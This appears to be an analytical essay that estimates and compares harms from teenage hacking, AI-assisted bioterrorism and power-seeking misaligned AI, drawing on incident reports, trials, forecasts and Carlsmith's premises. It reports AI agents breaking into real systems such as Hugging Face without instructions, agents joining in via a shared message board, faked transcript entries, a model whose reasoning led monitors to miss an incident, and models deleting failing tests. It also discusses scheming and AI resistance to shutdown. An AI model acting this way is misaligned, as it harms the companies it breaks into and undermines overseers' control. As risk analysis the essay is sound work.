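So far teenagers have taken more data than AI agents acting without instructions. The Kaikatsu suspect alone allegedly obtained 7.25 million people's records, while the Opus 4.7 runs reached several hundred rows of data. If one in 100 people whose data is taken suffers mild anxiety for a week, at the weight of 0.03 used above for fake nudes, the Kaikatsu case causes a loss of 72,500 × 0.03 × 1/52, or about 42 healthy life-years. The same assumption gives a loss of about one day of healthy life for the Opus 4.7 runs if the database held data on 500 people.

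Both figures are tiny compared with the 60,000 life-years estimated for fake sexual images in eleven countries. They also leave out the companies' costs, which may be the larger part of the harm. OpenAI mentions significant cost and delays to its research but doesn't give an amount.

Counting records understates the harm the agents could have done at Hugging Face. Administrator access to a platform where other developers get their software could enable far more harm than a list of internet cafe customers. The agents mostly used their access to look for clues about a test. That was lucky, which is a reason not to treat the actual damage as the expected damage.

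It is harder to judge whether either kind of break-in is becoming more common. Three arrests in Japan are too few to show a trend, and the AI companies' disclosures came close together partly because one company's report prompted another to search for incidents of its own. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". But the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of teenagers. Anthropic's first search found one bad run in about 23,500, and at that rate ten million runs would produce about 425.

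The rate may change. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models wrote each time that they believed they were in a simulation, which was true, so Anthropic is cautious about inferring from this improvement how they would behave outside the laboratory.

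Detection was slow for both kinds of break-in. Bandai's parent company reported its intruder to police in November 2025, and police first arrested the boy in June 2026. Anthropic's January incident also took about seven months to come to light. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, although it had had earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. An alert on 27 June led staff to the test, and they decided not to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the damaged system and resumed testing two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings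 the company missed or failed to act on.

Agents leave investigators a written record of their reasoning, and police rarely get anything so complete from a teenager. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, though it improved that monitoring with hindsight. The records are not fully reliable. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained faked entries, all of them small trials. One set of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

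The two kinds of break-in differ most in liability. A teenager who breaks into a company commits a crime, and Japanese police treated all three cases as crimes. They accused the Kaikatsu suspect of unauthorised access and obstruction of business. Hugging Face also reported its intruder to law enforcement, knowing that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. Its chief executive later said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that questions about liability would follow. Police can't arrest an AI agent, and a crime that requires intent is difficult to prove against a company whose agents did something it hadn't wanted. A negligence claim looks more likely to succeed, given the alerts in June and July.

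The hacked company can be at fault too. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications treated the exposure of Rakuten Mobile customers' information as a leak under telecommunications law. It noted that the company had known of the leak by 27 February 2025, the day the boys' arrests became news.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of an AI model have the same training and the same flaws, so a situation that causes one copy to misbehave is likely to cause many to misbehave. Engineers call this correlated failure. It is less of a concern with teenagers, because each decides separately whether to break into a company. Most have no wish to, and one teenager's decision is little evidence of what another will do.

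The four Opus 4.7 runs are a small sample, but they had no contact with one another. In each run, the model recognised at some point that its target was real, and it never stopped for that reason.

The Hugging Face attack is a much larger example, but it is harder to interpret. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Most were copies of one internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents could read one another's messages, and some took part because others were doing so. Shared flaws and peer pressure both made agents more likely to join, and we can't tell from the 90% figure how much each contributed.

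A shared test can also cause correlated failures. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one outside company, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a single supplier problem rather than four independent model failures.

Teenagers can act alike too. They copy each other's dares, and if they all use the same chatbot, they can all exploit the same weakness in it. Copies of a model also don't always act alike. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack on its own, but when Anthropic reran it from various points in the incident, it continued in most of the reruns.

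A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. In each row below, 1,000 actors together cause an average of one break-in a year. In the first row, each actor has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking in each year. In the second, the actors are copies with a shared flaw that has a one-in-100 chance of being triggered each year, and each copy then has a 10% chance of breaking in. In the last row, the chance of a trigger is one in 1,000, and every copy then breaks in.

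| 1,000 actors | Average break-ins a year | Chance of a year with none | Chance of ten or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choices | 1 | 37% | about 1 in 9 million |
| Partly shared flaw | 1 | 99% | about 1 in 100 |
| Fully shared flaw | 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

If a thousand break-ins in one year do exactly a thousand times as much harm as one, all three rows have the same expected harm and differ only in the tail. Someone who ranks problems strictly by expected harm should then be indifferent between them.

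But harm often grows faster than the number of break-ins, because the same few experts have to deal with all of them at once. If harm grows with the square of the number, ten break-ins do a hundred times the harm of one. Expected harm is then about 2 units a year for separate choices, about 101 for the partly shared flaw and 1,000 for the fully shared one, although the average number of break-ins is one in every row. It is an open question whether the square is the right rule, and for a company with good backups, harm might grow roughly in proportion to the number of break-ins.

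Correlation also makes past break-ins a worse predictor of future ones. With separate choices, a few years of police statistics predict the next year fairly well. With the partly shared flaw, 99 years in 100 pass without a break-in, so a developer could easily conclude from a quiet decade that its models were safe. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on her blog Planned Obsolescence, but people disagree about what it implies for the probability of a catastrophe.

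One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single decision can stop every copy. Police cannot stop teenagers this way. By 23 July OpenAI had reported all work with the responsible family of models shut down, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. But a shutdown only helps once somebody orders it, and OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the same test almost four weeks earlier.

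## Unskilled users and biological weapons

The teenagers in the cases so far could do only limited damage because they lacked the skill to do more. If AI gave an unskilled person the means to start a pandemic, teenage misuse would carry a small chance of killing millions of people, and that chance could add more expected harm than all the fake nudes and stolen records.

Few people want to kill strangers at random, but some do. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several people who work on biological risk point to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum shows that some groups are willing to carry out such attacks, but it had money and trained scientists, so it doesn't show that unskilled people could do the same.

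### The risk as a product

The expected harm that AI adds is a product of a few factors:

added deaths per year = people who try × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI) × deaths per success

Subtracting the harm that would happen without AI leaves only the harm that AI adds. The estimate of that harm is a product of several factors, so if any one is close to zero, the estimate is too. Two people can therefore agree about what AI can do and still disagree about the danger if they estimate the other factors differently.

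Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the factors for individuals or very small groups who make a virus to cause an epidemic. In his main scenario, a future AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps them plan the attack. He assumes no new precautions. The second row below follows from his other figures.

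| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could make the virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that one of them tries in a given year | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 19 million |
| Chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if there is one | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

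The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the yearly risk grows only sevenfold. Righetti thinks that biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience are the most likely to try, at about 0.3 per million a year, and that the groups who would gain most from AI are less likely to try.

Such an attack has no precedent, so he relied on case studies, interviews and comparisons with other rare events. His 90% range for the last figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median estimate rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000.

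The rows don't multiply out exactly, because Righetti ran a simulation with a range for each factor and reports its medians. Expected harm is an average, and a few terrible outcomes can pull an average far above the median. If his uncertainty follows a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the average is about four times the median. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year rather than 12,000.

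### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The chance of success is the one factor that researchers can test safely, at least in part. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and paid them to work alone in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

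Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a slightly lower chance of success. The models did seem to help people get started. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

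The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The simple comparison of the two groups is compatible with a success rate up to 2.62 times as high with AI, or about 17%. That would be a rise of almost 11 percentage points, slightly more than the 10 in Righetti's scenario. But his scenario involves making an influenza-like virus, which is much harder than the separate and partly simplified tasks in the trial.

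The results could overstate or understate the risk. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied. But a real attacker might practise with AI for longer than eight weeks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one language model.

AI helps novices much more with biology done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. A natural explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, the manual skill that people acquire only by practice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, had already objected that biological knowledge is only one part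 of the chain that leads to an attack.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) weakened that explanation by reanalyzing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose materials before doing any work by hand, and they could make that choice entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made manual skill look like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did. The models had often given wrong advice.

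According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate probably overstates the gain, since people who choose well may also be better at the hands-on work. Still, the trial's result may not hold for newer models.

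### The developers' ratings of newer models

Developers now treat their models as more dangerous than the trial suggests. OpenAI's safety report of November 2026, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates both models "High" for biological and chemical capability. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the same rating, one level below the maximum, for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI gives only to approved organisations. Anthropic's public model Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

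These ratings do not contradict the trial, because they rest largely on written tests. On a test about solving problems in virology experiments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% and human experts 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of virologists on such questions by early 2025, and that was evidently not enough to get a novice through the laboratory work. A high score is a reason for a developer to be careful, but it is weak evidence of how many more people could make a virus.

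Only another trial could settle that, and nobody has published a comparable one with models from 2026. One organiser of the earlier trial, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He would like to see such trials about every six months, though each result would still describe models that developers had already replaced.

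### What forecasters expect

The remaining evidence is expert judgement. For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain capabilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

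The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the test described above. The increase is worth at least

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 expected deaths a year

if the median forecasts are right. At 50 healthy years per death this is 60,000 life-years, which happens to equal the round estimate for fake sexual images in eleven countries. It would be less if the epidemic mostly killed old people, and much more if it killed millions.

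The epidemic is a worldwide risk, so it is fairer to compare it with the rough guess of 560,000 life-years lost worldwide to fake sexual images. The 1,200 deaths are equivalent to about a ninth of that. Righetti's figure of 12,000 added deaths equals 600,000 life-years, slightly more than the fake images, and the higher average of 50,000 deaths equals 2.5 million. The expected harm from catastrophic teenage misuse may therefore be similar to the everyday harm or several times larger.

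Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers mean that the risk is already 1.5%, five times the baseline. Later forecasts don't show such a jump. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 forecasters about a similar epidemic in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. This was a different panel, and its question also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything raise the estimate. The most likely explanation is that the virology test impressed forecasters less once a model had passed it.

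The second panel also forecast the laboratory trial, and greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Its median forecast was 27% with language models and 12% without. The virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%. After 65 of the forecasters learned the real result, their median estimate of the risk of an epidemic fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said the risk would be 0.7% if a later trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. But they expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. The corrected count from the notebooks is a reason to think 7% is too low.

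The panelists also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. The middle half of the second panel's first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. The everyday harms are far larger than the epidemic risk at the low end of that range, but may well be smaller at the high end.

Teenage misuse accounts for only part of this risk. "Human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, and deliberate attacks could come from states or trained scientists. Critics of novice trials argue that AI will help experts first and make them more dangerous than any beginner. Scientists already have some of the necessary skill. In a recent case that fits the critics' view, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*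 (2026).

The experts thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. They estimated the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing the safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The lower risk means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, or 42,500 life-years.

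Funding for such work has begun to arrive. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the experts' scenario came true and the lab achieved a tenth of this reduction for ten years, it would save 42,500 life-years at about £7,000 each, compared with $105,000 for the school lessons about fake nudes. The tenth is invented, and the lab also works on new medicines, but even if the estimate were ten times too optimistic, the lab would still cost less per life-year than the lessons.

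### Whether misuse comes first

Some people conclude from risks like this that misuse deserves attention before the alignment problem, because humanity will have to survive misuse first. They argue that AI improves in steps and that each new system reaches the public soon after the laboratories have it. They expect that before anyone builds an AI that could overpower humanity on its own, there will be a weaker one that could help a person do enormous damage, and that somebody will ask it to. They cite image generators as a precedent. OpenAI stopped its DALL-E from making pornography and pictures of famous people, but users soon made both with Stable Diffusion, a freely available rival.

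If misuse could end civilisation before misaligned AI does, any estimate of the danger from misalignment should be multiplied by the chance that misuse doesn't. Suppose that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe with a probability of 15% if nothing else ended civilisation first. A 10% chance that misuse does so only lowers that probability to 0.9 × 15% = 13.5%. To lower it below 5%, the chance of misuse ending civilisation first would have to be more than two in three. The order of the two dangers therefore makes little difference to the estimate unless misuse is extremely dangerous.

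Critics doubt that misuse by unskilled users is an extinction risk, at least early on. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be horrific, but AI research would continue afterwards. They think misuse could cause extinction only with a very powerful AI, and such an AI would be dangerous even if nobody misused it. Someone who told every new model to become superintelligent and destroy humanity might cause the disaster sooner, but probably not by much.

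This reply is weaker if a virus alone could kill everyone. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert on biological risk gave a 1% chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.01%. A smaller disaster could also matter if it frightened governments into halting AI development, since misaligned AI might then never be built.

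People who put misuse first also expect to solve misuse and alignment together. They argue that a model that refuses to do harm even for a cunning user should also refrain when nobody asks. Critics answer that a developer must already be able to control a model before it will reliably refuse bad orders. In the Hugging Face attack, nobody had ordered the agents to break in, so a filter on users' requests would have had nothing to block.

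SecureBio's tests partly support both sides. With its external filters switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2% of requests for help evading the checks on DNA orders, although earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request. So a developer can unintentionally lose a trained refusal between one model and the next, which is a small alignment failure. But the public product's separate filters blocked every request throughout, and they work even if the model itself would have helped. Stopping misuse evidently doesn't require solving the alignment problem, as long as the filters keep working.

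Even if misuse becomes a problem before misalignment does, work on alignment may need to start earlier. The METR post estimates that recent filters for biological and similar weapons took teams of engineers months to build, whereas nobody knows how long it would take to align an AI more capable than people. Months may still be too slow for models anyone can download, because a developer can't add a filter to a copy on someone else's computer.

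## Catastrophe from advanced AI with the wrong goals

No AI system has ever taken control away from humanity, so nobody can work out a rate from past cases. Forecasters who estimate the risk of an engineered epidemic can at least study natural ones. People who estimate the risk of an AI takeover either break it into steps and estimate each one, or collect overall guesses from many people. Neither method measures anything, but the first shows which step two people disagree about.

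### Six premises and their product

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, breaks the risk into a series of premises in his widely discussed paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The AI systems he considers can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true. The last two columns show the final result if that premise's probability alone changes by ten percentage points (the sixth can rise by only five).

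| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Final result if 10 points lower | Final result if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
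| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 5.4% |

No single change of this size matters much, but several in the same direction do. If all six probabilities were ten points lower, the result would be 1.6%. If they were all ten points higher (with the last capped at 100%), it would be 12.7%, about eight times as high.

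When Carlsmith tested low and high inputs, the results ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also considers the product a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

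### Where his reviewers disagree

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects reviews of the argument that Open Philanthropy requested, along with the reviewers' own probabilities. Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median is about 3%, but the average is about 17%, and the three highest estimates account for about 85% of that average. An expected-harm calculation that weights all twelve equally uses the average, so those three estimates largely determine the result.

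In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

| | Possible | Incentives | Alignment much harder | Trillion-dollar damage | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
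| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about whether powerful AI is possible by 2070, but their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on whether alignment is much harder and by a factor of 190 on whether humanity would lose power. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore do little to reduce their disagreement. The superforecasters are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest, which means they expect people to build dangerous systems but stop them in time.

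Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the risk at 0.5%, thinks competing AI systems, better cybersecurity and control over computing power would make it fairly easy to correct an AI with the wrong goals, unless one system improved explosively or many systems worked together to deceive people. He also suspects that the values of an AI that escaped correction would probably be only slightly wrong.

### Why training might produce the wrong goals

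The third premise depends on how developers make modern AI. They search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, rather than writing goals into it. Several different goals can produce the same score.

One possible failure is that the measure used to reward an AI is wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticises the wider argument but accepts that this happens. He mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

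An AI can also learn the wrong goal even if the reward is right. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The problem hadn't shown in training because the agent's behaviour there fitted either goal.

Such mistakes are easy to notice in a simple game but may be much harder to notice in a large model. Researchers still poorly understand how large models work, and a model with a goal its developers would object to would have a reason to hide it.

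### Why many goals make power useful

The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with almost any goal. Examples are money, computing power and staying switched on, since an AI can do little to pursue its goal once somebody turns it off.

Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An AI that sought power would actively work against the people who tried to contain it. It might hack computers to run more copies of itself, earn or steal money, or pay or blackmail people to do physical work. It could do this without hating anyone, simply because people were in its way.

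He also explains why this could fail. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, scientific experiments take time, and large installations are hard to hide. The defenders would have AI too. An AI that is better at hacking than any single person could still lose to a large, well-equipped organisation.

### Why people might not be able to correct the error

People usually make a technology safer after it causes accidents. Carlsmith expects much of this with AI, including recalls, new laws and perhaps global bans after a frightening failure. Some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans.

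But an AI that understands the benefits of power probably also understands what happens if it gets caught, so the period in which AI systems seek power clumsily and openly could be short. If safe systems are slower or less capable, careful companies also lose ground to careless ones. And people may see a problem clearly for decades without solving it. Scientists began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, and the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

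The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants nobody to build superhuman AI until scientists agree it can be done safely, takes this argument much further. Its researchers think that such AI would almost certainly cause a catastrophe if built with anything like today's methods. Developers can only test their safety measures on systems too weak to take over. Those measures will be untested on the first system strong enough to do so, and if they fail then, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

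Defenders of this view compare developing advanced AI to raising a dragon. What the owners learn from a baby dragon has to hold for an adult that can burn down the city, whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade. The defenders imagine two dozen relevant differences between early AI systems and ones powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If developers saw early signs of twelve and foresaw another six, six surprises would remain. If each had an even chance of being harmless, the chance that all six were harmless would be 1 in 64.

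Some critics who take the danger seriously still reject this as an argument for near-certain doom. A machine that works in America usually works in Australia, despite the many differences between the two places. If each of the six surprises had a 95% chance of being harmless, the chance that all six were harmless would be 74%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that first probability, which nobody has measured, so MIRI needs to show which differences would cause which safety measures to fail.

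If an AI behaves well only because it is waiting until it can successfully pursue other goals, its good behaviour in earlier tests is very little evidence of how it will behave later. Critics generally accept this, but doubt that AI systems will start to scheme in this way before researchers can detect or prevent it.

MIRI and its critics also disagree about timing. If AI systems about as capable as people exist for a few years before far more capable ones, developers could study the earlier systems and use them for safety research. One critic thinks three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. MIRI's side doubts that companies would use the time well, and points out that current models sometimes delete failing tests rather than fix the code.

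### Whether useful power means total power

Thorstad thinks the argument moves too quickly from what would help an AI to what the AI would do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who want more money or influence want to rule the world.

An AI system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument for catastrophic risk needs the much stronger claim that many AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

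He also doubts that advanced AI would misunderstand its instructions as badly as the agents with the tomatoes and keys. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, so it gives everyone tumours. When he proposed this plan to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. They define the power of a situation roughly as the future reward an agent can expect if it acts optimally, averaged over the rewards it might care about. They prove that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, situations with more options give at least as much power as those with fewer. In a simplified example, a patient agent can settle permanently in any of five states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally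 likely to be its favourite, the agent will want to stay on in four cases out of five.

Thorstad objects that resisting shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also shows that counting an agent's options to predict its behavior can lead to absurd conclusions. In his example, an agent can enter a "Dreamland" but never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 95 states, the same counting suggests that the agent will go there 95% of the time. If that were true, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible agent would probably see those 95 states as much the same, but then we can't infer how it feels about shutdown by counting options either.

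This is a strong objection to using the theorem as proof of danger. His evidence from GPT-4o is weaker, because a model can know that something is wrong and still do it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But trying to cheat on a test is far less extreme than trying to take over the world, so these incidents don't undermine his claim that no known case of a misgeneralised goal comes close to what the argument requires.

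Carlsmith's fourth premise is also less demanding than the claim the paper attacks, since it requires only that some of the systems in use seek power on a large scale. And a claim may be true even if the leading arguments for it fail. The paper is a good reason to lower the probabilities for the third and fifth premises, but not as far as the 0.1% and 0.5% that Thorstad gave in his review.

### How long chains of premises mislead

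An argument with many steps tends to produce a low probability. Six premises at 60% each multiply to 4.7%, so someone who hesitates to give any premise more than 60% will get a reassuring result almost regardless of the evidence about AI. People also find it hard, when judging a later premise, to imagine that the earlier ones are already true. If AI systems had just caused a trillion dollars of damage, that would be evidence that people are bad at controlling them, and the fifth premise should become more likely.

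Nate Soares of MIRI would reverse the argument, because he thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. If there were six, each with a probability of 60%, the chance of survival would be 4.7% and the chance of catastrophe 95%. The same caution about individual steps produces opposite conclusions, depending on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. Soares used only three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

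Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide how many things must happen. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a poor check, since he was already used to his first answer. Another check comes from a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. An estimate of 5% also means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter found very confident. People who are comfortable with the 5% figure but not the 95% figure don't yet have a stable estimate.

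The reviews contain some evidence that multiplying probabilities can mislead. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, below his overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median overall estimate of 1%. Part of that gap arises because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products, as in the bioterrorism estimate.

### Other estimates

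Surveys avoid long chains but usually don't reveal how people reached their answers. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives the medians from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. In its *2022 AI expert survey results*, the median probability of extinction or a similar outcome was roughly 5% to 10%. Its summary of the 2023 survey, which DailyAI quotes, gives a median of 5% or more. A newer panel consists of 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on extinction risks.

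| Date | Group | Question | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament experts | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | the same | 2100 | 2% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | the same | 2100 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | AI researchers (sample of 738) | AI causes extinction or something similarly bad | varies with wording | 5–10% |
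| 2023 | AI researchers (sample of 2,778) | the same | varies with wording | 5% or more |
| 2023 | 21 superforecasters | all six of Carlsmith's premises are true | 2070 | 1% |
| 2023 | 21 superforecasters | existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, if AGI exists by 2070 | 2200 | 6% |
| February 2026 | 59 summit attendees | extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

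The highest and lowest figures cover different outcomes. The summit's 25% includes nuclear war, engineered viruses, and futures in which people lose power but stay alive. Some attendees said such a future might not be bad. The 0.4% covers only extinction caused by AI.

Selection also affects these estimates, because people who think AI is harmless rarely attend a summit on existential risk. Even at that summit, answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Carlsmith worries that he has the same bias, since he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who share his concern. The AI Impacts samples are broader. In 2023, 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

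Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 0.4% estimate becomes about 0.005% a year and the 25% estimate about 0.4% a year. The experts' estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic is near the top of that range. The even spread is a simplification, since most of the risk from misaligned AI would come later. The tournament's organisers have studied why informed people still disagree this much after long debates.

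### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 should change

The easiest update concerns the first two premises. AI agents already plan long tasks and break into computer systems, and companies compete to build better ones. The median summit attendee gave an even chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. If we treat both premises as certain and keep the rest of Carlsmith's original numbers, the risk rises from 5.1% to

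100% × 100% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%

That is close to his revised estimate, without any new pessimism about alignment.

The break-ins of 2026 are evidence about the third premise, that alignment is much harder than building a useful but unsafe system. If such incidents are twice as likely when the premise is true, its odds rise from 40:60 to 80:60. Its probability then rises from 40% to 57%, and the final result becomes 14%. A pessimist would stop at that estimate, and might add that OpenAI did not act on its early warnings in time.

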